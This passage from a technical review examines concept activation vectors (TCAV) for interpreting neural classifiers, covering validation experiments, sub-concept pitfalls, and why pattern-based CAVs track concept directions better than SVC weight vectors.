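Before computing any scores, Kim and colleagues checked whether their vectors matched the intended concepts. They sorted pictures not used for fitting by the cosine similarity between their activations and the CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes with a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first, and a vector for "model women" ranked neckties worn by women highest. They also generated pictures with strong activations along a CAV, starting from a random image, and obtained recognisable knitted textures, corgis and huskies. Such pictures are useful for catching gross errors, but they are weaker evidence that a vector matches its concept, because Szegedy and colleagues had found that even random directions pick out pictures with something in common.

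The method was applied mainly to GoogLeNet and Inception V3. The concepts included colours, textures, objects, gender and race, none of which was a class in either network. Many of the results used pictures of rival concepts as the negative set, so the scores are relative. For example, the score of stripes for zebras is relative to dots and zigzags. The method identified stripes as important for zebras, red for fire engines and huskies for dogsleds. For dumbbells, "arms" scored higher than the other concepts. This agreed with earlier work, where pictures of dumbbells generated from a network had an arm attached.

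Some of the results suggested biases. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one racial category was relevant to "ping-pong ball", as other researchers had already suspected. The racial concept had more influence in layers closer to the output, while textures influenced the zebra score from earlier layers.

In one GoogLeNet layer, "dotted" received a high score for zebras. The significance test removed it, and "striped" always ranked first among the results that remained. Kim and colleagues present this as a success for the test. But the test removed nothing when Pfau and colleagues repeated two of the GoogLeNet experiments. Most of these findings also matched what the researchers expected, and they did not edit any pictures to see whether the predictions changed. The findings show that the method gives plausible answers, but they don't show that the answers are correct.

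In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues made the network classify two images as zebras with at least 99% confidence, one essentially noise and the other a slightly altered photograph of something else. The TCAV scores for these images were distributed differently from those for real zebras. The researchers suggest that this difference could be used to flag manipulated inputs, but they do not claim that it would be a sufficient defence.

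They also studied a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina. At grade 4, concepts that doctors use for the diagnosis had high scores and an irrelevant concept had a low score. At grade 1, the scores were high for a type of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor they consulted wanted the network to give these aneurysms less weight.

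A high sensitivity score for grade 1 means that moving the activations towards the aneurysm concept raises the network's output for grade 1. This would explain why the network answers "grade 2" only if the same movement raised the output for grade 2 even more, which has to be measured separately. The experiment therefore gave a specialist a specific hypothesis about an error, but it did not establish the cause.

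### Networks with a known answer

Kim and colleagues also checked the TCAV score on the captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers from their heatmap study. They trained one network on pictures with correct captions and three on pictures where a certain share of the captions had been replaced with random words, such as "rabbit". They again used accuracy on pictures without captions as the ground truth.

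For each class, they fitted one CAV to the pictures and another to the captions, with all other pixels shuffled. For cabs, all four networks had high accuracy without captions and high scores for the picture concept. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions relied more on the picture and had higher scores for the picture concept.

This experiment supports the score, but the support is limited. It compares only four networks, and even if the cucumber scores were unrelated to the networks' behaviour, they would be in the right order one time in 24. The ground truth is also approximate. Accuracy without captions shows whether a network can manage without the caption, so a network that normally uses both caption and picture could look as if it used only the picture. The experiment therefore tests whether the score ranks two concepts correctly, not whether a particular value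 is right. The results for cabs are more convincing. In the network whose captions were always right, caption and picture predicted the class equally well, yet the picture concept had the higher score, in agreement with the accuracy test. In that case at least, the score reflected more than the correlation between concept and class in the training data.

Goyal, Feder, Been Kim (the lead author of the 2018 paper) and colleagues used a stricter test in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019). They trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones and varied how well the bars' colour, red or green, predicted their orientation. Because they generated the pictures themselves, they could recolour a bar, keep everything else the same and measure how much the output changed. The average change is the true effect of colour on the output.

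| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.96 can be correct alongside an effect of 0.39, because the score measures the share of positive signs and not the size of the effect. The first row is more worrying, because the network ignored colour and the score should have been about 0.5. Goyal and colleagues also describe a case in which 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red, and the score was 1.0 even though the network again ignored colour. They suspect that the correlation between colour and class distorted the score. The vector for colour may have pointed partly towards orientation, or the score may have counted consistent but negligible sensitivities. Under either explanation,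 a concept can have a high TCAV score and make no practical difference.

The ranking was more accurate. In a second experiment, they pasted an object onto photographs of bathrooms and showers. The object's true effects in four networks were 0.13, 0.33, 0.60 and 0.69, and the TCAV scores were in the same order, at 0.72, 0.94, 0.99 and 1.00. The caption experiment had tested only the order of the scores, so the two results are compatible. However, the object's effect also grew with its correlation with the class, so this ranking cannot show whether the score follows the effect or the correlation.

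In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the method on medical images and dog photographs. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class as a misleading signal. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to pictures of other classes and required the prediction to switch to the marked class more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the comparison networks. This check is more direct than accuracy without captions because it measures the signal's effect when it is present.

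TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the analyst tested for them, and it raised few false alarms for networks that did not use them. It failed to detect the blur even when the analyst tested for it. If the misleading signal was not among the tested concepts, the scores of the other concepts did not clearly reveal the problem. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a related limitation, that an analyst may test several concepts mildly related to a prediction but omit the decisive one. The paper proposes also measuring how much of the network's accuracy an analyst can recover from only the positions of the activations along the chosen CAVs.

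### What people conclude from the scores

In Kim and colleagues' heatmap study, online workers did barely better than guessing. Each worker saw two types of heatmap for one network, with either fully reliable or random captions. In more than half of the conditions, the ratings either showed no significant difference between the concepts or favoured the wrong one. Whenever one type of heatmap conveyed the right answer, the other did not.

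In the 2018 paper's study, the workers saw only heatmaps, and Kim and colleagues compared the TCAV scores with the ground truth themselves. The study therefore doesn't show whether people draw better conclusions from TCAV scores, though it is sometimes read as showing that they do. Yeh and colleagues, for example, write that people almost always gave the right answer when they had TCAV scores, but the 2018 paper describes no group that saw them.

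Adebayo and colleagues later made this comparison with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a network that relied on a misleading signal, the median rating was 4 without any explanation. Among participants who did not know about possible misleading signals, the median was 3 with TCAV scores, heatmaps or a list of influential training pictures. Among those who knew what signals to look for, it was still 3 with heatmaps or training pictures, but 2 with TCAV scores, which means that this group tended to reject the faulty network.

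## Sensitivity to sub-concepts

"Sub-concept" can mean either an attribute of a class, such as stripes for zebras, or a narrower category within it, such as distant cars within cars. The two meanings call for different measurements. Every photograph of a distant car is also a photograph of a car, but a photograph of stripes may show a zebra, a tiger or a deckchair.

An analyst studying an attribute usually wants to know whether the class score depends on it. The concept sensitivity of the zebra score along the CAV for "striped" measures this directly. An analyst studying a narrower kind of a concept, such as distant cars, may first want to know whether the network distinguishes it from other kinds of the same concept. A classifier that separates distant cars from near ones tests this. The analyst can then calculate how a class score changes along the direction from near to distant. A direction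 from random photographs to distant cars works for neither the test nor the calculation, because it consists mostly of what all cars have in common.

### Random negatives and sibling negatives

Mean differences show why. Let each word below stand for the average activations of a set of photographs:

distant − random = (car − random) + (distant − car)

This holds for any activations, because the average for cars cancels out. The first bracket is the mean-difference direction of the parent concept, and the second is the difference between the average for distant cars and the average for all cars. If cars differ much more from random photographs than distant cars differ from other cars, using random negatives largely recovers the parent's direction.

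For example, suppose a layer has two activations, one that rises with the presence of a car and one that rises with its distance. The average activations are (0, 0) for random photographs, (4, −1) for photographs of near cars and (4, 1) for photographs of distant cars. Half of the car photographs show distant cars, so car photographs average (4, 0) overall. For one photograph of a garage, the gradient of the "garage" score is (1, −2), so the score rises with the presence of a car and falls with its distance. Scaling each mean difference to length one gives the following sensitivities.

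| Concept set | Negative set | Mean difference | Concept sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Random | (4, 0) | 1.00 |
| Near cars | Random | (4, −1) | 1.46 |
| Distant cars | Random | (4, 1) | 0.49 |
| Distant cars | Near cars | (0, 2) | −2.00 |

"Distant car" seems to support the class when the negatives are random, but it counts strongly against the class when the negatives are near cars. Both results are correct, because adding a distant car to an empty scene raises the class score, while moving a car farther away lowers it. The TCAV score uses only the signs, so with random negatives it would not distinguish near cars from distant ones here.

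Kim and colleagues noticed that the CAVs of related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from perpendicular. In the example above, the vectors for near and distant cars against random photographs are only 28 degrees apart. To make finer distinctions, they proposed relative CAVs, which use related concepts as negatives. For "striped", the negatives are dotted and meshed pictures, and each of the other two patterns is likewise compared with the remaining pair. Features that the patterns share are then present on both sides of the boundary. If a shared feature shifts all three averages equally, it cancels exactly when the CAV is a difference of means. They used relative CAVs for the signs of diabetic retinopathy and the zebra results.

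An analyst who has not sorted the siblings can use a mixed set of cars as negatives. If a share *p* of the mixed set shows distant cars, then

distant − car = (1 − *p*) × (distant − near)

so the vector is shorter but has the same direction. This works less well for a linear SVC, because distant cars now appear on both sides of the boundary. With far more activations than pictures, the SVC can still separate the two sets, but it has to use accidental features to do so.

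Relative CAVs can also mislead. If stripes have no effect on a class score and dots lower it, moving from dotted to striped raises the score, so stripes look important. Conversely, a network might recognise zebras by any high-contrast pattern. Its sensitivity to "striped rather than dotted or meshed" could then be close to zero, even though adding stripes to a plain horse would raise the zebra score. Fitting one vector against random pictures and another against sibling concepts can distinguish these cases.

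### How a parent concept can hide its parts

Testing only the parent concept can also mislead. If near cars make up a share *p* of the concept set and distant cars the rest, the mean difference for cars is the weighted sum of its parts:

car − random = *p* × (near − random) + (1 − *p*) × (distant − random)

Taking the dot product of both sides with the gradient gives the same relation for sensitivities, as long as the vectors have not been scaled to length one. Suppose the sensitivity is +1 for near cars and −1 for distant ones. With equal shares of each, the sensitivity for cars is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and it stays zero if the vector for cars is scaled. Cars then seem to have no effect on the network, even though it responds strongly to both kinds.

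The shares of near and distant cars are those in the analyst's concept set, so the sensitivity can change even when the network does not. If an image search returns 80% near cars, the sensitivity is 0.6, and if it returns 80% distant cars, it is −0.6.

This identity is exact for mean differences but not for an SVC, whose vector depends on the support vectors. Suppose that the random pictures lie at (0, 0), one kind of car at (2, 1) and another at (4, −1), and that the gradient is (0, 1). The unscaled sensitivities to the two kinds are +1 and −1. With equal numbers of each kind, the mean difference is (3, 0) and its sensitivity is 0. A linear SVC with a high *C* gives a vector along (2, 1), because the cars at (4, −1) lie outside the margin and have no influence. Scaled to unit length, this vector has a sensitivity of 0.45. Adding a hundred more pictures at (4, −1) would change the direction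 of the mean difference but not the SVC.

In this example, the SVC hides one part completely instead of averaging the two. The effect is probably less extreme in real layers, because most pictures there can be support vectors. With a very low *C* and sets of equal size, the SVC vector is parallel to the mean-difference direction, so the parts can cancel as before. Testing the parts separately solves both problems.

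### Explicit and implicit abuse

*Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022) did this for classifiers that detect abusive language. Explicit abuse uses openly hostile words, while implicit abuse relies on insinuation or stereotypes. The paper tested the two separately for anti-Asian tweets about COVID-19, with 100 hand-picked examples per concept. It used two sets of implicit examples, from the EA and CH data sets, to check whether the source mattered.

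General-purpose classifiers were sensitive only to explicit anti-Asian abuse, as was a classifier trained on CH, which consists mostly of explicit abuse related to COVID-19. Only the classifier trained on EA was sensitive to the explicit concept and both implicit ones. A single test for "anti-Asian abuse" with mostly explicit examples could have given a positive result for all of these classifiers and hidden this difference.

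According to *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), this work found its vectors by averaging the activations of the concept examples instead of using a linear classifier, to reduce the influence of randomly chosen negatives. However, leaving out the negatives amounts to using the point where all activations are zero as the negative set, so the vector for implicit abuse also contains whatever is common to all tweets. This does not undermine the main result, because the vector for explicit abuse contains the same common part. A classifier that is sensitive to one vector and not the other must be responding to a difference between them.

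*Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023), a later study of abusive language, went back to fitted boundaries. It trained many linear classifiers on the activations of the language model RoBERTa, each with a different subsample of the concept examples and of the random ones. Kim and colleagues varied only the random examples in their repeated fits. Varying both also shows how much the result depends on which concept examples a fit includes, although all the subsamples still come from one collection.

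### One vector per picture

So far, the analyst has had to think of the sub-concepts in advance. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) proposes a way to find them from photographs in which someone has outlined each object. A layer of an image network produces a stack of small maps, called channels, each with one number per position. For each photograph of a car, the method finds one weight per channel such that the weighted sum of the maps is high inside the car's outline and low outside it. These weights are the local concept embedding.

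Mikriukov and colleagues still use a linear classifier, though not an SVC, and they classify positions within one photograph rather than whole photographs. Their loss function comes from Net2Vec, an earlier method that fits a single vector to all the photographs of a concept. They instead fit a vector to each photograph, group these vectors by similarity, and average each group to get a vector for a sub-concept.

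They calculated that repeated fits to random samples would be unlikely to find a rare sub-concept. Suppose that 10 of 100 car photographs show distant cars and each fit uses 10 photographs. The probability that at least seven of a fit's 10 photographs show distant cars is less than one in a million. In nearly every sample, most photographs show other cars, so the fit averages out the sub-concept.

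Mikriukov and colleagues applied the method to four image classifiers and two object detectors, which also locate objects in a picture. The main data set contained 2,382 photographs with 19 kinds of people, animals and vehicles. They found separate groups for near, mid-distance and distant cars in both detectors, but only for near and mid-distance cars in the classifiers. They suggest that this is because the classifiers learned from photographs dominated by a single object, and because the deeper layers of classifiers typically have too few positions to represent small objects well.

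This result is suggestive, but it depends on a threshold for separating groups of cars that the researchers set by hand. Each vector also separates a car from its own background, so a group may reflect the surroundings as much as the car. For people, the groups included tennis players, skiers and surfers. The researchers consider this sensitivity to context useful for finding similar scenes, but it makes the groups harder to interpret as kinds of object.

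The boundaries between parent concepts were also unclear. When Mikriukov and colleagues sorted the vectors of all concepts into groups, the most common concept in each group accounted for only 22 to 61% of its members on average, depending on the network and layer. Trucks overlapped with cars and buses, partly because the label "truck" covered vans, pickups and semi-trailers, and partly because some vehicles were labelled both car and truck.

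When used to outline objects, the group averages did about as well as Net2Vec's single vector, or slightly better. This is weak evidence that the groups describe the concept better, because the comparison used the best-matching group average, while Net2Vec had only one vector. The experiments also do not show whether the networks use the difference between near and distant cars. To test that, an analyst could repeat a group's channel weights at every position, treat the result as a CAV and calculate the sensitivity of a class score to it.

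### Splitting concepts at earlier layers

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, dispense with both outlines and classifiers. They collect the pictures that the network assigns to a class, cut crops from them and record the crops' activations in a table *A*, with one row per crop. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates the table as a product:

*A* ≈ *U* × *W*ᵀ

Each column of *W* is a concept vector, and each row of *U* lists how much of every concept a crop contains. Neither table may contain negative numbers, so the method describes each crop as a sum of parts. For the class "chain saw", the parts seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. An analyst might not have thought to test some of these attributes of the class.

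The method can then split a concept further by taking the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorising their activations at an earlier layer. It uses an earlier layer because a classifier has to bring all pictures of a class together by the end, so later layers tend to merge concepts that were still separate before. This step often produces narrower kinds of a concept, so the same procedure can produce both types of sub-concept.

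Fel and colleagues tested whether the splits made sense to 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople. In one task, participants saw five crops from the same class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept. In another, they chose whether a crop fitted better with its sub-concept or with the parent concept.

| Task | Experts | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Found the odd crop out, parent concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% |
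| Found the odd crop out, sub-concepts | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| Preferred the sub-concept to the parent | 76.1% | 75.0% |

Participants would find the odd crop 20% of the time by guessing, so the concepts were fairly coherent even before splitting. The improvement from splitting was statistically significant for laypeople (p = 0.043) but not for experts (p = 0.18). The preference for sub-concepts was much clearer, but this is partly to be expected, because a smaller group of similar crops will usually seem a better match for one of its members than a larger and more varied group.

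To measure whether the network uses a concept, Fel and colleagues replaced the gradient with larger changes to the concept amounts in *U*. They multiplied these amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilt the activations and recorded the class score. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of the variation in the score due to that concept, alone or in combination with others. The class score fell faster when they deleted concepts in order of this index than in order of TCAV scores. However, the index is never negative, so a concept that lowers the score can rank as high as one that raises it, and an analyst still needs a signed measure to tell whether a sub-concept counts for or against a class.

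### Necessary and sufficient concepts

A positive sensitivity does not show whether stripes are necessary or sufficient for the network to answer "zebra". Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, proposed scores for these relations. A concept is necessary for a class if every picture that the network assigns to the class contains the concept. It is sufficient if the network assigns every picture containing the concept to the class. Two more scores measure whether the concept's absence is necessary or sufficient.

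What we should expect depends on the meaning of "sub-concept". An attribute such as stripes may be necessary for "zebra" but not sufficient, since tigers also have stripes. A narrower kind such as "distant car" should be sufficient for "car" but not necessary. If it were necessary, the network would be failing to recognise near cars.

The method replaces the linear classifier with a copy of the network's later layers, which starts with the original weights and learns to detect the concept. The reasoning is that if these layers cannot learn to detect a concept from the activations, the original network cannot have used it either. Both versions then process an unlabelled set of typical pictures, giving each picture a class probability *T* and a concept probability *C* (unrelated to the *C* of an SVC).

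For a threshold *t*, a picture counts against necessity if *T* is above *t* and *C* is below 1 − *t*. At *t* = 0.3, a picture with a zebra probability of 0.9 and a stripe probability of 0.2 is such a counterexample. The method computes two shares:

- among the pictures with *T* above *t*, the share with *C* above 1 − *t*
- among the pictures with *C* below 1 − *t*, the share with *T* below *t*

It takes the harmonic mean of the shares and averages this over all thresholds *t* from 0 to 1. If *T* and *C* are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, both shares equal *t*, so the score is 0.5. Scores above 0.5 support the relation, and scores below 0.5 count against it.

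Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili trained a network on pictures of dogs and cats with the matching word written on each. The caption "dog" had a necessity score of 0.98 for the class "dog". In a network trained with random captions, they found no noticeable relation between caption and class. They then tested the caption "cat" on dog and cat pictures with both captions, so half the captions were wrong. The score for the caption being incompatible with the class "dog" was 0.96, but the sensitivity of the dog score to the caption was positive for every picture, whether they used a linear concept classifier or their own. Evidently, a small step towards the caption had a different effect from the caption itself.

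The scores measure how often two predictions occur together in a set of pictures, which does not in general establish cause and effect, despite the paper's title. If all the zebras in the set have stripes, stripes will appear necessary even for a network that recognises zebras only by their manes. The caption test avoids this problem by including all four combinations of animal and word. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili acknowledge that the choice of pictures affects the scores and recommend pictures that resemble those the network will encounter in use. Such pictures make the scores more relevant to practice, but they also preserve the correlations that make the scores hard to interpret.

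To describe how concepts combine, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict the network's answers from the concept predictions. Each branching point tests one concept, so a path through the tree represents a combination, such as "A and B but not C". A tree can therefore represent a class that requires either both A and B or both C and D, which a weighted sum of the four concepts cannot do. The researchers built trees for the class "zen garden" in a network that classifies scenes, and for a network that grades knee arthritis from 0 to 4. The knee network used 16,249 X-ray images. In its tree, finding a sign of the disease usually led to a higher grade, as doctors would expect.

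A tree is only useful if its concept classifiers are accurate and its outputs usually match the network's. In the scene network, ready-made classifiers for sheep, cows and elephants at the last hidden layer all responded most strongly to pictures with dirt fields, such as racecourses. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili conclude that this layer had merged the species into a general animal concept, since the network's task did not require telling them apart. They recommend starting at the last layer and working backwards until the concept becomes detectable. Fel and colleagues move to earlier layers for a similar reason.

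### Models with built-in hierarchies

Another approach is to build the hierarchy into the network. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) starts with a concept embedding model, a network that learns to predict labelled concepts and bases its final answer on them. This network represents each concept by an embedding, a list of numbers that mixes a "present" version and an "absent" version, weighted by the predicted probability that the concept is present. A model trained with the label "contains vegetables" may also encode onions and carrots in this embedding, although nobody labelled them.

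To find such sub-concepts, the method replaces the linear classifier with a sparse autoencoder trained on the embeddings. This network learns to reconstruct its input from a long list of features, only a few of which can be active at once. The researchers use the features as new labels to train a second model, in which every concept has its own sub-concepts.

Hill and colleagues matched the discovered features with concepts that they had left out of the training labels. They scored the new model's predictions of these concepts by the probability that it ranks a random picture with the concept above one without it, where guessing gives 0.5. The average score on each of five data sets was between 0.85 and 0.93, compared with 0.73 to 0.88 for a model with the same structure but no discovered labels. These averages include only features that matched a known concept reasonably well, so they do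 not show how many discovered features were meaningful.

For ImageNet, which lacks suitable labels, the researchers named the features automatically and asked 20 people to judge them. Participants accepted 68% of the names as examples of the parent concept or synonyms for it, compared with 4% for random words. They agreed that a picture showed the named sub-concept in 55% of cases, compared with 1% for random pictures. The features were clearly not random, but 39% of the pictures did not show the named sub-concept. Either the grouping or the automatic naming may be the cause.

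These models allow a more direct test than a gradient does of whether a sub-concept affects the answer. A person can correct a wrongly predicted sub-concept, for example by marking that a dish contains onions, and see whether the final answer improves. Such corrections tended to raise accuracy, although some had no effect or lowered it very slightly. The added hierarchy lowered accuracy on the main task by at most two percentage points compared with the original concept embedding model. However, the method requires training a new model with concept labels, so it cannot explain how an existing network without such labels handles near and distant cars.

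## Whether the classifier's weights point towards the concept

A concept sensitivity measures the effect of stripes only if the vector points in the direction that stripes shift the activations. A linear SVC is trained to separate striped pictures from plain ones, and the vector that separates them best can point in a different direction. This can happen even with unlimited data and a concept that shifts every picture's activations by the same amount.

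*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains that a large classifier weight need not mean a brain region is involved in a task, although neuroscientists often read it that way. In the paper's simplest example, one sensor records the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second reading from the first leaves the pure signal, so the best classifier gives both sensors weights of equal size, even though the second records none of the signal. The paper calls the heartbeat a distractor and warns that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place.

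The same thing can happen in a layer of an image network. Suppose the first activation equals a picture's brightness, plus 1 if the picture contains stripes, and the second equals the brightness alone. A striped picture of brightness 3 lies at (4, 3), and plain pictures of brightness 3 and 5 lie at (3, 3) and (5, 5). The first activation alone can't identify stripes, because it is higher for the brighter plain picture than for the striped one. But the first activation minus the second is 1 for every striped picture and 0 for every plain one. Given enough pictures of varying brightness, a linear SVC with a high *C* learns to use this difference, so its weight vector points along (1, −1). Adding stripes to a picture moves its activations along (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away from the weight vector.

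### A sensitivity with the wrong sign

Two activations rarely share a distractor so exactly. In a more realistic version, the concept still shifts the average activations by (1, 0), but within each set the two activations are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. A weight vector separates the sets well if, along its direction, the distance between their averages is large compared with the spread of the pictures around those averages.

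For weights (1, *m*), the distance between the averages is always 1, because the concept does not affect the second activation. The variance of the weighted sum is

1 + 1.6*m* + *m*² = 0.36 + (*m* + 0.8)²

which is smallest at *m* = −0.8. The best weights are therefore proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from the concept's own direction. They reduce the standard deviation from 1 to 0.6. With a boundary halfway between the averages, the classifier labels 80% of pictures correctly, compared with 69% for a boundary perpendicular to (1, 0). A linear SVC with many pictures and very weak regularisation approaches the same direction, since a smaller spread at the same distance means a lower average hinge loss.

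Suppose that the gradient of a class score is (0.5, 1). The concept moves the activations along (1, 0), which raises the score at a rate of 0.5. Scaled to length one, the classifier's vector is (0.78, −0.62), which gives a sensitivity of 0.5 × 0.78 − 1 × 0.62 = −0.23. The sign is wrong because moving along this vector also lowers the second activation, and this reduces the score by more than the rise in the first activation increases it. If every picture in the class had this gradient, the TCAV score would be 0 instead of 1. Held-out accuracy would not reveal the error, because the misleading vector is the more accurate classifier.

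Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the general formula for this two-dimensional case in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. If the activations have standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and correlation *c*, the best weights are proportional to (1, −*cs*₁/*s*₂). The uninformative activation gets no weight only if the correlation is zero, and it can get more weight than the informative one. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, only the first sensor carries information about the task, but the best weights are (1, 2), which is 63 degrees from the concept's direction.

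These weights correctly describe how the classifier works. Wilming and colleagues show that setting the second weight to zero makes its predictions worse. The mistake is to read the weights as describing what the concept does to the activations.

### Predicting the activations from the concept

Haufe and colleagues address this by reversing the prediction. A classifier predicts the label from the activations, and they call its weights a filter. A pattern instead describes how each activation changes with the quantity the classifier extracts. For a single concept, the pattern consists of the covariance of each activation with the classifier's score.

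In the example with correlation 0.8, the score is *a*₁ − 0.8*a*₂. Its covariance with the second activation is 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0. If the sets are equally large, the variance of the first activation over all pictures is 1.25, of which 1 is the variance within each set and 0.25 comes from the concept. The first activation's covariance with the score is therefore 1.25 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.61. The pattern is (0.61, 0), which points exactly along the concept's direction.

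Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied this idea to concept vectors. Their pattern-based CAV uses the concept label *t* directly, so it needs no classifier:

*h* = cov(*a*, *t*) / var(*t*)

Let *t* be 1 for concept pictures and 0 for negatives, and let *p* be the share of concept pictures. The covariance between the activations and *t* is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the two average activations, and the variance of *t* is *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the covariance by the variance leaves the difference between the averages.

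FastCAV, the averaging method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, gives the same direction, whatever the sizes of the sets. With each word standing for the average activations of those pictures, its vector is

concept − all = (1 − *p*) × (concept − negative)

FastCAV and the pattern-based CAV are the same vector when scaled to length one. Pahde and colleagues recommend this vector because it differs from the SVC's, while Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend it because it is similar enough to replace the SVC's and takes much less computation.

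The mean difference also handles differences in scale correctly. Multiplying an activation by ten makes the concept shift it ten times as far, so the matching entry of the mean difference also grows tenfold. Pahde and colleagues prove that the matching weight in an unregularised logistic regression instead shrinks to a tenth of its size.

However, distractors cancel out of the mean difference only on average. With 50 pictures per set in the example above, chance differences between the sets would typically change each entry of the vector by about 0.2.

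### Comparing vectors with a known direction

Pahde and colleagues tested whether SVC vectors in real networks diverge from the concept's direction, using concepts they could add and remove. They printed timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-ray images of children's hands, and exchanged body parts in computer-generated birds. For each picture, they subtracted the activations without the concept from those with it and treated the difference as the true direction. They then averaged the cosine similarity between these differences and each CAV.

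The pattern-based CAV was closer to the true direction than the SVC's vector at all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, for all three data sets. The SVC was better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it. Rescaling the activations brought the SVC's vector closer to the true direction, but the pattern-based CAV was still closer. The pattern-based CAV was also much less affected when the researchers deliberately mislabelled some of the pictures. For the timestamps, they also tried CRAFT, the factorisation method of Fel and colleagues. Its best vector was closer than the SVC's but not as close as the pattern-based CAV.

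This way of defining the true direction favours vectors based on averages. The average of the paired differences is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. A pattern-based CAV computed from the same pairs equals this average of the "true" directions, so hardly any other vector could score higher. A pattern-based CAV computed from other pictures still estimates the same average, as long as the pictures with and without the concept differ only in the concept.

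The definition still suits concept sensitivity, which is meant to describe what happens when the concept is added and everything else stays the same. It would be a poor standard for judging how well a vector detects the concept. In the brightness example, stripes move the activations along (1, 0), but the right direction for detecting them is (1, −1). The pattern-based CAV's success in this test is therefore unsurprising. The finding that SVC vectors in trained networks were farther from the shift is more informative, since they could have coincided with the mean difference.

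### Consequences for sensitivity scores

Pahde and colleagues next examined whether the choice of vector changes the TCAV score. In a two-dimensional simulation, the concept moved the activations along (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the gradient of the class score, (1, −1), so the true sensitivity was zero. The sensitivity computed with the pattern-based CAV was always zero, but with the SVC's vector it varied with the direction of the distractor.

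To test trained networks, they used FunnyBirds, a tool for generating pictures of artificial birds. They defined each of ten classes by one part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, and chose all other parts at random. A network can recognise these classes only by the defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern-based CAVs reached the largest possible distance, 0.5, for every class, while the SVC and three other linear models did not. For some wings in VGG16, noise in the SVC's vector outweighed the correct contributions and made the sensitivity negative, much as in the worked example. Most of the fitted classifiers were more than 90% accurate on new pictures, so poor classification does not explain the errors.

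The measure has two weaknesses. It treats scores of 0 and 1 as equally good, although a score of 0 would mean that the defining part consistently lowers the class score. And every part tested was relevant, so a method that gave extreme scores to all concepts would also have passed.

In a third network, ResNet18, all the methods got perfect results. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to the sensitivity being spread over the whole picture instead of concentrated on the defining part. The reason may be simpler. After its last block, ResNet18 only averages the activations over all positions and forms one weighted sum per class. Any fixed vector at that point, even a random one, gets a TCAV score of 0 or 1, because only weighted sums remain. The perfect results would then be no evidence about the vectors.

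### Removing learned shortcuts

Using the vectors to repair a network tests them without depending on paired differences. Pahde and colleagues inserted a timestamp into 1% of the training photographs of melanoma, and the networks learned to treat timestamps as a sign of melanoma. The researchers then continued training with a penalty equal to the square of the concept sensitivity along the CAV for timestamps, which discourages the network from relying on that direction. If the vector is wrong, the penalty suppresses something else and the network continues to treat timestamps as a sign of melanoma.

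To measure the shortcut, they inserted a timestamp into every test picture. The uncorrected VGG16 was 82% accurate on clean pictures but only 28% accurate on timestamped ones. Correcting it with the SVC's vector raised accuracy on the timestamped pictures to 36%, while the pattern-based CAV raised it to 69%. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed, at 81% and 80% respectively. They repeated the experiment with other networks and with hand X-rays, where they had brightened 20% of the training images of one age group. The table shows accuracy on test pictures that all contain the misleading signal.

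| Network | Signal | Uncorrected | SVC vector | Pattern-based CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Timestamp | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| VGG16 | Brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| ResNet50 | Timestamp | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| ResNet50 | Brightness | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Vision Transformer | Timestamp | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
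| Vision Transformer | Brightness | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

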